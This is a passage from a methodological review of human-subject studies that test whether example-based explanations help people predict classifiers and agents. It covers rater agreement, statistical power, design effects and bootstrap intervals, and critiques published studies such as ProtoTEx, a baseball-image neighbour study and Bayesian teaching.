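alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less than that. It compares raters with each other and never with the model. In this invented example, two groups of three raters predict the classifier's output for four reviews:

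| | Classifier's output | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | negative | positive, positive, positive | negative, negative, positive |
| Review 2 | negative | positive, positive, positive | negative, positive, negative |
| Review 3 | positive | negative, negative, negative | positive, positive, negative |
| Review 4 | positive | negative, negative, negative | negative, positive, positive |
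| Alpha | | 1.00 | −0.22 |
| Average accuracy | | 0% | 67% |
| Accuracy of the majority | | 0% | 100% |

Group A might be people who give the true label for reviews the classifier got wrong. They agree perfectly but know nothing about the classifier. Group B has a negative alpha, but its majority is always right.

Low agreement is normal when a task is hard. Suppose the two labels are equally common, every rater is right with probability a on every item, and their errors are independent. Two raters then disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), against one half by chance, so

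alpha ≈ 1 − 4a(1 − a) = (2a − 1)².

Raters who are right 60% of the time will have an alpha of only 0.04, and even 90% accuracy gives 0.64. Clark and colleagues found similarly low agreement among real raters. People judging whether a story was written by a person or the language model GPT-2 were right 62% of the time, significantly better than chance, with an alpha of 0.10. The formula gives 0.06, and the difference could arise because some stories fooled most people and others fooled almost nobody. With a newer model, GPT-3, accuracy fell to about 50% and alpha to between 0 and 0.05.

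A prediction study should therefore not discard its data because agreement between raters (alpha) is low. High agreement with low accuracy is more informative, since it means raters share a wrong idea of the model. If this pattern appears only when raters see the supporting examples, the examples may have misled them.

### What a majority vote measures

Some studies combine several raters' answers to each item by majority vote. The result then measures how well a group predicts the model, rather than how well one person does. If each of five raters is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time. If each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. Voting therefore turns a 10-point gain for individuals into a gain of about 15 points for the group, without any rater having learned more.

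Voting can also lower accuracy, because it reinforces whatever most raters believe about an item, even when they are wrong. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on half of the items and 30% of the time on the other half, so the average rater scores 60%. A majority vote of five raters is right on 99% of the easy items but only 16% of the hard ones, or 58% overall.

A unanimous rating is better evidence than a narrow majority, but it can still be wrong. In *Small but Mighty*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) compared crowdworkers with an expert on whether sentences had been simplified correctly. They estimated that when all three crowdworkers approved a sentence, the expert would approve it more than about 80% of the time. When none did, the figure was below about 10%.

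Adding raters also makes the vote more stable, which is different from making it more accurate. In *ACORN*, the majority rating of two people had a correlation of about 0.81 with the majority rating of all five. The correlation was 0.89 for three people and 0.91 for four. Some of that correlation was inevitable because the smaller groups were drawn from the same five people, and it doesn't show that the five were right.

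If an auditor will read the examples alone, the main result should be individual accuracy. Majority accuracy is the right measure if a panel will vote on what the model is likely to do.

### "No idea" answers and confidence scales

When raters can say that they don't know, their scores depend on how willing they are to guess. Suppose two raters each know the classifier's output for 20 of 40 reviews and have no idea about the rest. One guesses on the rest and averages 75%. The other answers "no idea" 20 times and scores 50% if researchers count those answers as errors, or 100% if they leave them out. Examples can also change how willing people are to guess, as they may have done in ProtoTEx.

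Researchers who need a "no idea" option can treat that answer as a separate outcome. *Learning from How Users Interpret* analysed "No", "Uncertain" and "Yes" as three categories in its question about acceptance. A prediction study could likewise report right, wrong and "no idea" answers separately.

Confidence scales don't reliably identify guesses either. Clark and colleagues let raters answer "definitely" or "possibly", then merged the two for most of their analysis. For stories, accuracy fell from 62% with GPT-2 to 48% with GPT-3, but the share of "definitely" answers fell only from 52% to 48%. Keeping only the confident answers would have discarded about half of the data and still left many guesses in.

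People also use scales differently, so one rater's "definitely" may be another's "possibly". Hase and Bansal adjusted for this in ratings of explanation quality by measuring each rating against that rater's own average. The same adjustment suits confidence ratings, because researchers can then test whether each person is right more often when they feel surer than usual.

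## How many raters and items are needed, and how should the confidence interval be computed?

In ProtoTEx, raters scored 50% with prototype examples and 43.3% with random ones. Other raters would have produced slightly different figures, so the 6.7-point difference needs a confidence interval, a range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. For two independent groups, the usual 95% interval is

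p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of responses. The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, which is largest when accuracy is 50%.

If Das and colleagues split their 540 responses evenly over the six conditions, each condition had 90, and the margin of error for the difference in accuracy between two conditions is ±14.5 percentage points. Prototype examples could then have made raters anywhere from 8 points less accurate to 21 points more accurate than random examples did.

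The published percentages fit 60 or 120 responses per condition better than 90. For example, raters gave no answer in 3.33% of the cases where the classifier was right. Those cases made up half of the items, so 3.33% could be 1 response in 30 or 2 in 60, but no whole number of responses out of 45 gives that percentage. The margin is ±17.8 points with 60 responses per condition and ±12.6 with 120. The interval includes zero with 60, 90 or 120 responses, so the study doesn't establish that prototype examples help people predict the classifier better than random ones.

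### How many responses would settle it?

Power is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant difference if a true difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of independent responses this takes in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power to 80%. Detecting a difference between 50% and 43.3% then requires about 870 responses per condition. With 90 responses per condition, the power would be only about 15%.

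Smaller gains take more responses to detect. If raters score 50% without examples, detecting a gain of 10 percentage points takes about 385 responses per condition, and detecting a gain of 5 takes about 1,560.

Low power also distorts statistically significant results. With 90 responses per condition, the observed difference has to be at least 14.5 points to be significant. If the true difference is 6.7 points, every significant result in the right direction will be more than twice the true difference. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* calls this exaggeration a Type M error and a significant result with the wrong sign a Type S error.

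The number of responses needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected. Das and colleagues say their 540 responses exceed "the necessary 70" for a between-rater study, citing a guide to eye-tracking research. But 70 responses split between two conditions would give 80% power only if the difference were about 30 points or more.

Researchers should plan for the smallest gain that would matter to someone using the examples. The figure of 870 is useful for planning a new study of a 6.7-point gain, but researchers should not judge a finished study by calculating power from its own result. That calculation only restates the p-value, so a result with p = .05 always has a calculated power of about 50%.

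### Why 20 answers from one person don't count as 20 people

These sample sizes assume that every response comes from a different person. When each rater gives m answers, the variance of a condition's average accuracy is larger by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two answers from the same rater are than answers from different raters. It is 0 if all raters are equally accurate and 1 if each rater is either always right or always wrong. With 20 answers per rater and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the study would need about 1,700 responses per condition instead of 870.

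Even a ρ of 0.05 allows for noticeable differences in skill among raters. If average accuracy is 50%, their true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

The table shows what it takes to match 870 independent responses per condition when ρ is 0.05.

| Answers per rater | Design effect | Raters per condition | Responses per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 870 | 870 |
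| 5 | 1.20 | 209 | 1,045 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 85 | 1,700 |
| 40 | 2.95 | 65 | 2,600 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 52 | 5,200 |

Going from 20 to 100 answers per rater reduces the number of raters needed by 33 but triples the number of responses. However many questions a rater answers, they never provide more information than 1/ρ independent responses, which is 20 here. A study with fewer than 44 raters per condition therefore can't reach the target. Extra answers make the estimate of each rater's accuracy more precise, but they don't show how accurate other people would be.

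The true ρ may be much larger than 0.05 if an explanation makes sense to some people and not to others. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, found this pattern in a forward simulation study with 200 participants. The explanations highlighted parts of a line chart, and the researchers varied how much of the highlighting was in the right place. Even when all of it was, only some participants predicted the simulated AI's decisions well above chance. Less accurate highlighting reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

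Suppose half of the raters score 50% and the other half 90%. Then ρ is about 0.19, and with 20 answers per rater the design effect is 4.6. Baer's study had about 50 participants per condition and 20 test questions. With ρ = 0.05 and accuracy near 50%, a study of that size has 80% power for a difference of about 9 points between two conditions. If the raters were split as above, the difference would have to be about 12 points for the same power.

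This formula applies when one group of raters sees the examples and a separate group doesn't. If each rater answers both with and without examples, the precision depends instead on how much the gain from the examples varies between raters.

### What more raters can't fix

A study with thousands of raters and 20 film reviews can measure very precisely how much examples help on those reviews, but this doesn't show whether they help on other reviews. Using the same reviews in both conditions doesn't solve the problem, because the examples may help people with some reviews and mislead them about others.

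Suppose the gain varies between reviews with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 20 reviews, the choice of reviews alone adds a standard error of 20/√20, or 4.5 points, so the margin of error is ±8.8 points even with unlimited raters. Detecting an average gain of 6.7 points with 80% power would take about 70 reviews, again with unlimited raters. No rater has to answer all 70, since researchers can give each cohort a different 20.

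*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared automatic scores for explanations with people's ratings of them. Its main limit was the number of items, with only 25 or 30 explanations per dataset. The researchers calculated that this gave them 80% power to detect correlations of 0.50 or more, but by the method they name, 25 explanations give only about 73%. Using seven automatic scores to explain 15% of the variation in ratings would have taken about 89 explanations. More participants would have made each explanation's average rating more precise, but the correlation would still have been calculated from only 25 or 30 points.

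The researchers defend the sample by arguing that an automatic score has little practical use unless it correlates strongly with people's judgments. This argument is reasonable when the aim is to replace human ratings, but it would be a poor defence for a study of supporting examples, where a gain of 5 or 10 points could still be useful.

### Simulating the study before running it

Formulas become awkward when a study has several conditions and both raters and items vary. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* recommends simulation instead:

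1. Assume a size for the effect, and for how much raters and items vary.
2. Generate an artificial dataset with the planned numbers of raters and items.
3. Run the planned statistical test on it.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often the test finds a significant effect in the right direction.

That share is the statistical power. To assess human ratings of computer-generated text with this method, the researchers collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a language-technology conference. In 69% of the experiments, people rated 100 items or fewer, and 57% of the experiments had three ratings per item.

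With the variation found in most of the datasets examined, a study with three workers and 100 items had less than 80% power unless the two systems differed by at least a fifth of the rating scale. Even with unusually little variation, detecting a difference of a twentieth of the scale took at least ten ratings of each of the 100 items. These figures apply to scores on a scale. Answers in a prediction study are right or wrong, so it needs its own simulation.

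The first step is difficult because papers rarely report how much their raters varied, but a pilot can measure this. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fitted a mixed-effects model to pilot answers from 57 people, then replaced the pilot's effects with the effect sizes the researchers wanted to detect. Simulations with 100 to 500 participants showed that 300 would give more than 80% power, and the final sample was 304. Replacing the effects was sensible because a small pilot can easily overstate a gain, which would make the main study too small.

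Many researchers instead assume a "medium" effect and enter it into a standard program. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), an experiment on conversational help with AI explanations, arrived at 53 participants per condition this way. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), an experiment on people creating things together with AI, arrived at 78 per group.

In the second study, a "medium" effect meant half a standard deviation. On a prediction test, the standard deviation depends on how many questions each rater answers. If average accuracy is 50% and ρ is 0.05, raters' scores on 20 questions have a standard deviation of about 16 points, so a medium effect is 8 points. With five questions, a medium effect is about 12 points. A target in percentage points is clearer because its size doesn't change with the number of questions.

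### Resampling raters and items

The confidence interval has to account for each rater giving several answers. One way to do this is the bootstrap, which uses the data to imitate running the study again with different people. In a study with 85 raters per condition, researchers randomly draw 85 raters from each condition with replacement, so some raters appear more than once and others not at all. They keep all of each drawn rater's answers and calculate the difference in accuracy between the conditions. They repeat this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences forms the 95% confidence interval.

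Drawing single answers instead of whole raters would treat answers from the same person as independent. With a design effect of 1.95, the correct interval is about 40% wider than the one that method gives. If each ProtoTEx rater answered all 20 items and ρ was 0.05, the margin would grow from ±14.5 points to about ±20.

When the same people take part in every condition, researchers can calculate one difference between conditions for each person and resample those differences. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of explanations in medical diagnosis, did this with 10,000 resamples.

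Resampling only raters shows how the result might change with new people and the same reviews. Resampling both raters and reviews shows how it might change if the reviews were new too. Each answer is then counted the number of times its rater was drawn multiplied by the number of times its review was drawn. If a rater is drawn twice and a review three times, that rater's answer on that review counts six times. When both conditions use the same reviews, each repetition should use the same draw of reviews for both, so that differences in difficulty between reviews still cancel.

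Hase and Bansal used this second version. They describe resampling both users and items within each condition, although in the notes to their results they mention only the number of responses. Their intervals are therefore meant to reflect variation among both users and items, as they should.

However, each of the study's ten conditions had only about four user tests, and a bootstrap can't make up for having so few raters. Resampling four raters with replacement can produce only 35 different groups, and it understates the variance between raters by about a quarter.

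### Twenty tests and two small p-values

Two of Hase and Bansal's twenty results had p-values below .05 (.014 and .032). If no method had any effect and the twenty tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one p-value below .05 and a 26% chance of two or more.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the .05 threshold by the number of tests. With twenty tests the threshold is .0025, and neither result passes. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with .05/20, the next with .05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. Here it stops at the first comparison, because the smallest p-value, .014, is larger than .0025.

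Correcting for twenty tests may be too strict, because the tests overlap and each response counts toward two of them. But even if we correct only for the five methods within one column of results, the threshold is .01, and neither result meets it. The gain from prototypes in the counterfactual test is worth testing in another study, but it isn't evidence that prototypes work.

Corrections for multiple comparisons also increase the sample a study needs. Keeping 80% power takes nearly twice as many raters at a threshold of .0025 as at .05. *Partnering with Generative AI* planned its sample with a threshold of .0125 for this reason. A study needs fewer raters if researchers name one main comparison in advance, such as supporting examples against random examples with matching labels, and present the others as exploratory.

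### Deciding in advance when to stop

Naming a main comparison only helps if readers can check that the researchers chose it before seeing the results. Researchers can make this possible by preregistering the study, which means filing a dated public record of their hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis plan before they collect data. They can still run other analyses afterward, but readers will know which ones were planned.

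The record should also say when data collection will end. Suppose researchers test for a difference after every 20 raters, up to 100, and stop as soon as p falls below .05. If the examples have no effect, running up to five tests raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the number of raters in advance, or by planning the five tests and using a stricter threshold of about .016 for each.

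Stopping rules that depend only on numbers of participants don't give any method extra chances to reach significance. For example, Hase and Bansal waited until every condition had at least three complete tests, then assigned the remaining participants to the composite method, which made the conditions unequal in size.

*Partnering with Generative AI* shows how a plan can leave room for exclusions. Its power analysis called for 78 people per group, but the researchers preregistered 100. They recruited 502 people in total and removed 16 under rules set beforehand, including 10 who failed an attention check.

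### Showing that examples make no difference

A non-significant result doesn't show that examples have no effect. Baer and colleagues describe their comparison of 85% correct and fully correct highlighting as inconclusive, and they don't conclude from it that small errors in an explanation are harmless.

To support a claim of no effect, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the largest difference they consider too small to matter, then calculate a 90% confidence interval. They claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. The tests check whether the effect is above the margin's lower limit and below its upper limit.

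Suppose the equivalence margin is 5 points either way. With 90 responses per condition, the 90% confidence interval for the ProtoTEx comparison runs from about −6 to +19 points, so the data can't show either that prototype examples beat random ones or that the two are equally good.

Showing equivalence takes a large study. If the true difference is zero and accuracy is near 50%, a test with a 5-point margin needs about 1,700 independent responses per condition for 80% power. If each rater gives 20 answers and the correlation between answers from the same rater is ρ = 0.05, the study needs about 170 raters per condition.

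A one-sided version, the non-inferiority test, is enough when the question is whether a method that needs less compute is nearly as good as one that needs more. For instance, researchers might test whether examples found by word overlap are at most 5 points worse than those found with influence functions. This takes about 1,240 independent responses per condition. For either test, researchers must choose the margin before they see the data, because a wide enough margin can make almost any two methods look equivalent.

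### How large are the studies in practice?

Most studies of explanations are much smaller than these calculations require, and most papers on explanation methods don't test them on people at all (*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, 2025). *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 studies that did involve people. Their samples, counted across all conditions, ranged from 3 to 680 participants and averaged 95, and 81 studies had fewer than 100. *SPHERE* (2025), a survey of research on human-AI systems, found more than 30 participants in only 5 of 39 papers.

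Even fewer studies test training examples on their own. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 studies, of which 14 used example-based explanations. Only three of those 14 used no other kind of explanation.

Researchers seldom explain how they chose their sample size. In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2023) examined 220 user studies published between 2012 and mid-2022. They found no justification for the sample size in 88.2% of the studies, even though they accepted reasons as weak as a limited budget or consistency with earlier studies. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 88.1% reported no power analysis. Ninety-nine of the 126 drew conclusions about people or users in general, but their samples were not significantly larger than those of studies with narrower conclusions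 (p = .061). When Peters and Carman excluded papers that had not been peer-reviewed, the studies with broader conclusions did have significantly larger samples (p = .027).

Comparing a sample with what is customary is a weak way to justify its size. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) had 100 participants in two groups. It supports this number with a power analysis and with the fact that the median study at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, has 20 participants. The comparison with CHI studies shows that the sample is larger than usual, but not that 100 is enough, because the usual study may be too small.

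### What should a paper report?

Readers can only recalculate a result if the paper gives the numbers behind it. Das and colleagues' percentages leave at least three possible sample sizes per condition. Such gaps are common. In the papers from EMNLP 2019, 34% of the experiments didn't report the number of ratings per item, and 28% didn't report the number of workers. A prediction study should report:

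- the numbers of raters, items and responses in each condition, and how many items each rater answered
- how many people the researchers excluded from each condition, and why
- the accuracy and the number of non-answers in each condition
- the difference in accuracy between conditions, with its interval and whether the researchers resampled raters, items or both
- how much accuracy varied between raters, and how much the gain varied between items
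- the planned sample size, the gain it was meant to detect and the rule for stopping
- every comparison the researchers tested, including those that showed nothing

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* also recommends that researchers share their anonymised raw data and analysis code. For a prediction study, a table with one row per response is enough, with columns for an anonymous rater ID, the item, the condition, the rater's answer and the model's output. Other researchers can then compute ρ from the table instead of guessing it when they plan their own studies.

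Peters and Carman also suggest writing in the past tense about the people who took part, such as "participants preferred" rather than "people prefer". For the film-review classifier, a suitably limited claim would be "these examples helped 85 crowdworkers predict the outputs for 20 reviews".

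## Do similar examples help people predict image classifiers and driving agents?

People take in photographs faster than film reviews, so a study of an image classifier can ask each rater about many more items. In *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 Mechanical Turk workers for 60 predictions each and showed one group the nearest neighbours of 40 of the images.

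### Four neighbours and a baseball classifier

The classifier decided whether a photograph was about baseball. Most of the photographs without baseball showed other sports. A general-purpose neural network turned each photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a second model learned to sort these lists into the two classes.

For each image, raters said whether they thought it was about baseball, predicted the classifier's answer and rated their confidence, and then received feedback. The images came in three blocks of 20. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw the image's four nearest neighbours in a row beneath it, while the control group saw only the image. The table gives the average number of correct predictions out of 20.

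| | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Neighbour group | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Always predicting that the classifier is right | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The gap of 1.5 images in the third block is statistically significant (p < .0001). The reported t-statistic implies a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 2.0 images, or 5 to 10 percentage points, far narrower than the interval for ProtoTEx.

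However, the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 images in every block, so a rater who always predicted a correct output would have scored 14, as Glasgow and colleagues point out. The neighbour group scored 14.3, with an interval of about 13.9 to 14.7 if the two groups were of equal size and varied equally. The neighbours helped raters do about as well as that strategy, but the data don't show that raters did better.

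The control group would have scored higher by always predicting that the classifier would agree with their own labels. They labelled about 98% of the images correctly, so this would have given them a score of about 13.8. They scored 12.8 because they sometimes predicted that the classifier would make a mistake, and these predictions were wrong more often than right.

Neighbours could have raised the score by leading raters to predict fewer classifier mistakes, or by helping them better tell which images it would get wrong. Glasgow and colleagues give only the total score, so we can't tell which happened. A score of 14.3 could mean that raters predicted 13 of the 14 correct outputs and 1.3 of the 6 errors, or 11 of the correct outputs and 3.3 of the errors.

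The final block also slightly overstates the benefit of seeing neighbours. The control group improved from 12.0 to 13.4 with feedback alone, then fell to 12.8. Harder images can't explain the drop, because the order of the last two blocks varied between raters. Averaged over those two blocks, the neighbour group led by 1.0 image. It had led by 0.3 before it saw any neighbours, which leaves a gain of about 0.7 images in 20, or 3.5 percentage points.

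### What did raters take from the neighbours?

Raters in the neighbour group did better when more of the four neighbours belonged to the class that the classifier would give. Copying the neighbours' class would produce the same pattern, even without visible labels, because anyone can see whether a photograph shows baseball. Glasgow's team deliberately used many images whose neighbours belonged to the other class, so copying must have misled raters on some of them. Comparing raters' scores with the score for always choosing the majority class among the neighbours would show whether raters did better than they would have by copying.

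The neighbours came from a two-dimensional map of the whole image set, so some may not have been training examples. Glasgow and colleagues made the map with t-SNE, which reduces each long list of numbers to two numbers while trying to keep similar items together. The closest images on the map are therefore not necessarily the closest in the full representation. The map also did not use the second model, the only part trained to separate baseball photographs from the rest.

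No group saw four random images, whether or not those matched the neighbours' mix of baseball and other sports. The study therefore can't show whether it mattered that the neighbours resembled the image.

Seeing the neighbours also made raters less accurate at labelling the images. In the first block, the neighbour group labelled 98.9% of images correctly. With neighbours on the screen, their accuracy fell to 92.4% and then 93.4%, while the control group stayed at about 98%. That is more than one extra mistake per block on a task that people find very easy. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that raters had begun to judge images as the machine does, which they call "mechanomorphizing". Raters may instead have taken the neighbours as a hint about the correct label.

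The neighbours had already shifted the raters' own labels, which undermines any check that compares those labels with the raters' predictions. Asking raters for their own labels before showing them the neighbours would solve the problem. The shift matters even more in a different task, where people label images with a model's help.

Neighbours also seemed to lower confidence slightly, to 4.75 out of 7 compared with 4.89 in the control group (p < .001). But this test treats the 5,960 ratings as if each came from a different person. With 40 ratings per person, an intraclass correlation of 0.08 would be enough to make the difference non-significant. The true correlation is probably much higher, because people use rating scales so differently.

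The raters' comments suggest that some of them did learn about the classifier. One successful rater first thought that bats and gloves mattered most, but ended up looking at the field and the uniforms. Another reported only growing confusion. The neighbour group wrote more about the classifier and less about the details of each image than the control group.

### Examples chosen for a simulated learner

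Unlike a neighbour search, Bayesian teaching takes account of what a person will infer from the examples. It chooses examples that would lead a simulated learner to the model's answer. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, tested it with a version of ResNet-50, a neural network that recognises objects in photographs.

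Suppose the classifier labels a picture of a barn "flagpole". The method tries many sets of four training images, two of flagpoles and two of barns, and scores each set:

score = f(picture | flagpoles) / [f(picture | flagpoles) + f(picture | barns)]

Here f(picture | flagpoles) measures how well the picture fits a category that the learner knows only from the two flagpole images. A set's score is the probability that the simulated learner answers "flagpole", as the classifier did, rather than "barn". The simulated learner uses the classifier's internal representation, so the score predicts human raters' answers well only if images that are close in that representation also look similar to the raters.

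Raters can't copy the label when they see two examples of each category, because the labels are always tied. But the examples can still reveal the classifier's answer in a subtler way, because the method uses that answer to find examples that make the picture look like a flagpole. A rater who picks the category that looks more like the picture is then getting the answer from the examples, much as a label copier would.

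The raters were 631 Mechanical Turk workers, split across 15 conditions. For each of 150 pictures, they predicted which of two categories the classifier would choose, without feedback. Some saw examples, some saw heat maps of the pixels that mattered to the classifier, and some saw both or neither. In some conditions, "Category A" and "Category B" replaced the real names. A session took about 15 minutes, or six seconds per picture, which is little time to study a picture and four examples, each with a heat map.

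### Belief projection

Belief projection means expecting the model to give the answer you would give. It is easy to see in this study because the classifier was wrong on 100 of the 150 pictures. Someone who knew every true label and always projected would predict all 50 correct outputs and none of the errors, and score 33%.

Raters who saw neither examples nor heat maps came fairly close to this, predicting 85% of the correct outputs and 33% of the errors. Projection was stronger when people knew the categories. Seven other people had marked which pairs of categories they could tell apart. For pairs that all seven could tell apart, compared with pairs that none of them could, raters' odds of predicting the classifier's output were about three times as high when it was right and about 60% lower when it was wrong.

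Raters who saw helpful examples and heat maps correctly predicted 55.0% of all outputs, compared with 49.8% for raters who saw neither. Yang and colleagues conclude that the explanations reduced belief projection. The last two rows of the table show what the scores would be for more accurate classifiers if raters behaved the same way.

| | Neither | Examples and heat maps | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
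| Correct outputs predicted | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.4 |
| Errors predicted | 32.5% | 44.0% | +11.4 |
| All items, one third of outputs correct (as tested) | 49.8% | 55.0% | +5.2 |
| All items, half of outputs correct | 58.9% | 61.4% | +2.5 |
| All items, nine tenths of outputs correct | 80.0% | 75.4% | −4.6 |

The explanations made people less likely to choose the true label, whether the classifier was right or wrong. Because two thirds of the outputs were errors, choosing the true label less often raised people's scores. A rater who knew every true label and always chose the other answer would have scored 67%, well above both groups. Based on these figures, the explanations would make people worse at predicting any classifier that is right more than about 64% of the time.

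### Helpful, random and misleading examples

We also can't attribute the 5.2-point gain to the examples, because the same raters saw heat maps. Yang and colleagues used all 15 conditions to estimate the effects of heat maps and examples separately. Heat maps made people better at predicting errors and worse at predicting correct outputs, which is the pattern in the table. Examples had no significant effect on either (p = .49 for errors and p = .11 for correct outputs).

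Helpful examples, which all scored above 0.8 with the simulated learner, led to higher accuracy than the examples in the "random" condition, but only when the classifier was right (p < .0001). The difference was 0.77 in log-odds, enough to raise accuracy from 80% to about 90%. When the classifier was wrong, the difference was 0.06 (p = .08), enough to raise accuracy from 33% to about 34%.

Yang's team chose the "random" examples so that their scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two fifths of the sets therefore scored below 0.4 and pointed the simulated learner away from the classifier's answer, so helpful examples were compared partly with misleading ones. If examples as a whole made little difference but helpful ones beat random ones by 0.77, the random ones must have done harm. Rough arithmetic from the two regressions puts helpful examples about 0.25 above no examples and random ones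 about 0.5 below. Where raters without examples score 80%, that means about 84% with helpful examples and 70% with random ones. Most of the apparent advantage of helpful examples would then come from random examples making raters' predictions worse.

Examples helped people most when the category was unfamiliar and, again, the classifier was right. When the classifier was right about a familiar category, examples made people worse at predicting its output. When the classifier was wrong, examples helped people on familiar categories and hurt them on unfamiliar ones.

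Yang and colleagues suggest that examples give people a working idea of unfamiliar categories, which fits the results well. Someone who can't tell two breeds of terrier apart can learn the difference from four photographs and then name the dog correctly. Their answer will match the classifier's when the classifier is right and differ when it is wrong. They have learned about terriers, just as Ford and Keane's participants may have learned about Kannada digits, but they may know no more about the classifier than before.

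In the study, all raters who saw helpful examples saw the same 150 pictures with the same examples, and the regressions include an intercept for each rater but not for each picture. The comparison of helpful and random examples uses 62,820 answers, but the effect depends on only 50 correctly classified pictures. The tiny p-value is therefore weak evidence that the effect holds for other pictures.

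### Which examples do people prefer?

In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues asked 74 people which examples they thought had influenced the classifier more. Each person saw a picture, its category and two pairs of training images from that category. Half chose between a helpful pair and a pair drawn at random, this time from the whole category. The other half chose between a helpful pair and a misleading one.

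People chose the helpful pair over the random one 53% of the time and over the misleading one 64% of the time. Each person made 67 choices, so 53% means choosing the helpful pair only about two more times than chance would give. The preference for helpful pairs was stronger when the categories were unfamiliar.

The result shows that people can usually recognise a badly misleading example. Nobody in this experiment predicted an output, so it doesn't show that the examples people prefer would help them predict anything. Yang and colleagues also had no independent measure of which pair had influenced the classifier. The two experiments are hard to compare because "random" meant something different in each.

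### A driving agent on familiar and unfamiliar roads

An agent chooses actions instead of labels, so predicting it can mean predicting whether it will succeed. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, Kenny introduced a way to make an agent choose its actions by comparing its situation with prototypes, which a person had to pick by hand. Vamshi and Yang (2026) automated this step in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. Their method learns one representative point for each action, such as braking, and uses the closest moment from the agent's own recorded driving as the prototype.

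They tested the prototypes with two groups of 25 people, using an agent that drives a car in a simple racing game. One group saw the prototypes. The other read that the car had learned from "millions of simulations" and that no explanation was available. Everyone then looked at 20 scenes and rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely. The car drove safely in the ten scenes from the ordinary track and failed in the other ten, which had new types of road and red obstacles.

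Both groups gave similar ratings to the familiar scenes. The group with prototypes rated the unfamiliar scenes closer to "unsafe", while the other group overestimated the car's safety. Vamshi and Yang conclude that prototypes help people anticipate failures. They report no averages, significance test or confidence interval in the text. A study with 25 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the groups' averages only if that difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect.

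The choice of scenes is a bigger problem than the sample. The car succeeded in all the familiar scenes and none of the unfamiliar ones, so a rater could get all 20 right by judging whether the road looked normal. The prototypes showed raters what a normal road looks like, but any few frames from the ordinary track would have done the same. The other group saw no such pictures, and the phrase "millions of simulations" may have made the car sound dependable.

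It makes sense for a passenger to become suspicious of unfamiliar roads. To show that people learn anything more specific from prototypes, a study would need a group that sees random frames from the agent's driving. It would also need unfamiliar scenes that the car handles well and familiar ones where it fails.

Participants also rated how well the automatic and hand-picked prototypes represented each action. They scored the two sets about equally for acceleration and slightly preferred the hand-picked ones for the other actions. The study didn't test whether people predicted the car's actions better with one set than with the other.

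Larger studies of driving have used other kinds of explanation. CW-Net, a later system that Kenny helped to develop, explains a self-driving car's behaviour with concepts that people understand. According to MIT AeroAstro, it significantly improved people's predictions in online studies with real driving situations from Las Vegas. This result is encouraging for explanations of driving agents in general, but it doesn't show whether examples help.

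### Prototypes made by an image generator

Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), in *ProDG*, dispense with training examples altogether. Their method is meant for classifiers whose data nobody may look at, such as medical records. An image generator produces the prototypes, and the method adjusts the generator's input until its pictures strongly activate one channel of the classifier's internal representation and little else. The measure is called purity:

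purity = activation of the chosen channel / length of the whole list of activations at the same spot

A purity of 1 means that no other channel responds there. A person then sees generated pictures for the channels that contributed most to the classifier's output. These pictures fit the definition of a prototype, but they can't show the images the classifier learned from.

In the user study, people saw an image with two explanations and chose the one that matched the image better. One explanation started from classes that strongly activated the relevant channels, and the other started from random classes. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, people chose the intended explanation 73% of the time (p = .00003). They were less accurate on photographs of birds, whose species look much alike.

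This task measures whether the generated pictures look like the image. A person could choose correctly by seeing fur in both, without knowing what the classifier would output. The random explanation is a useful control for measuring resemblance, but to test prediction, participants would have to say which label the classifier gives, with and without the pictures.

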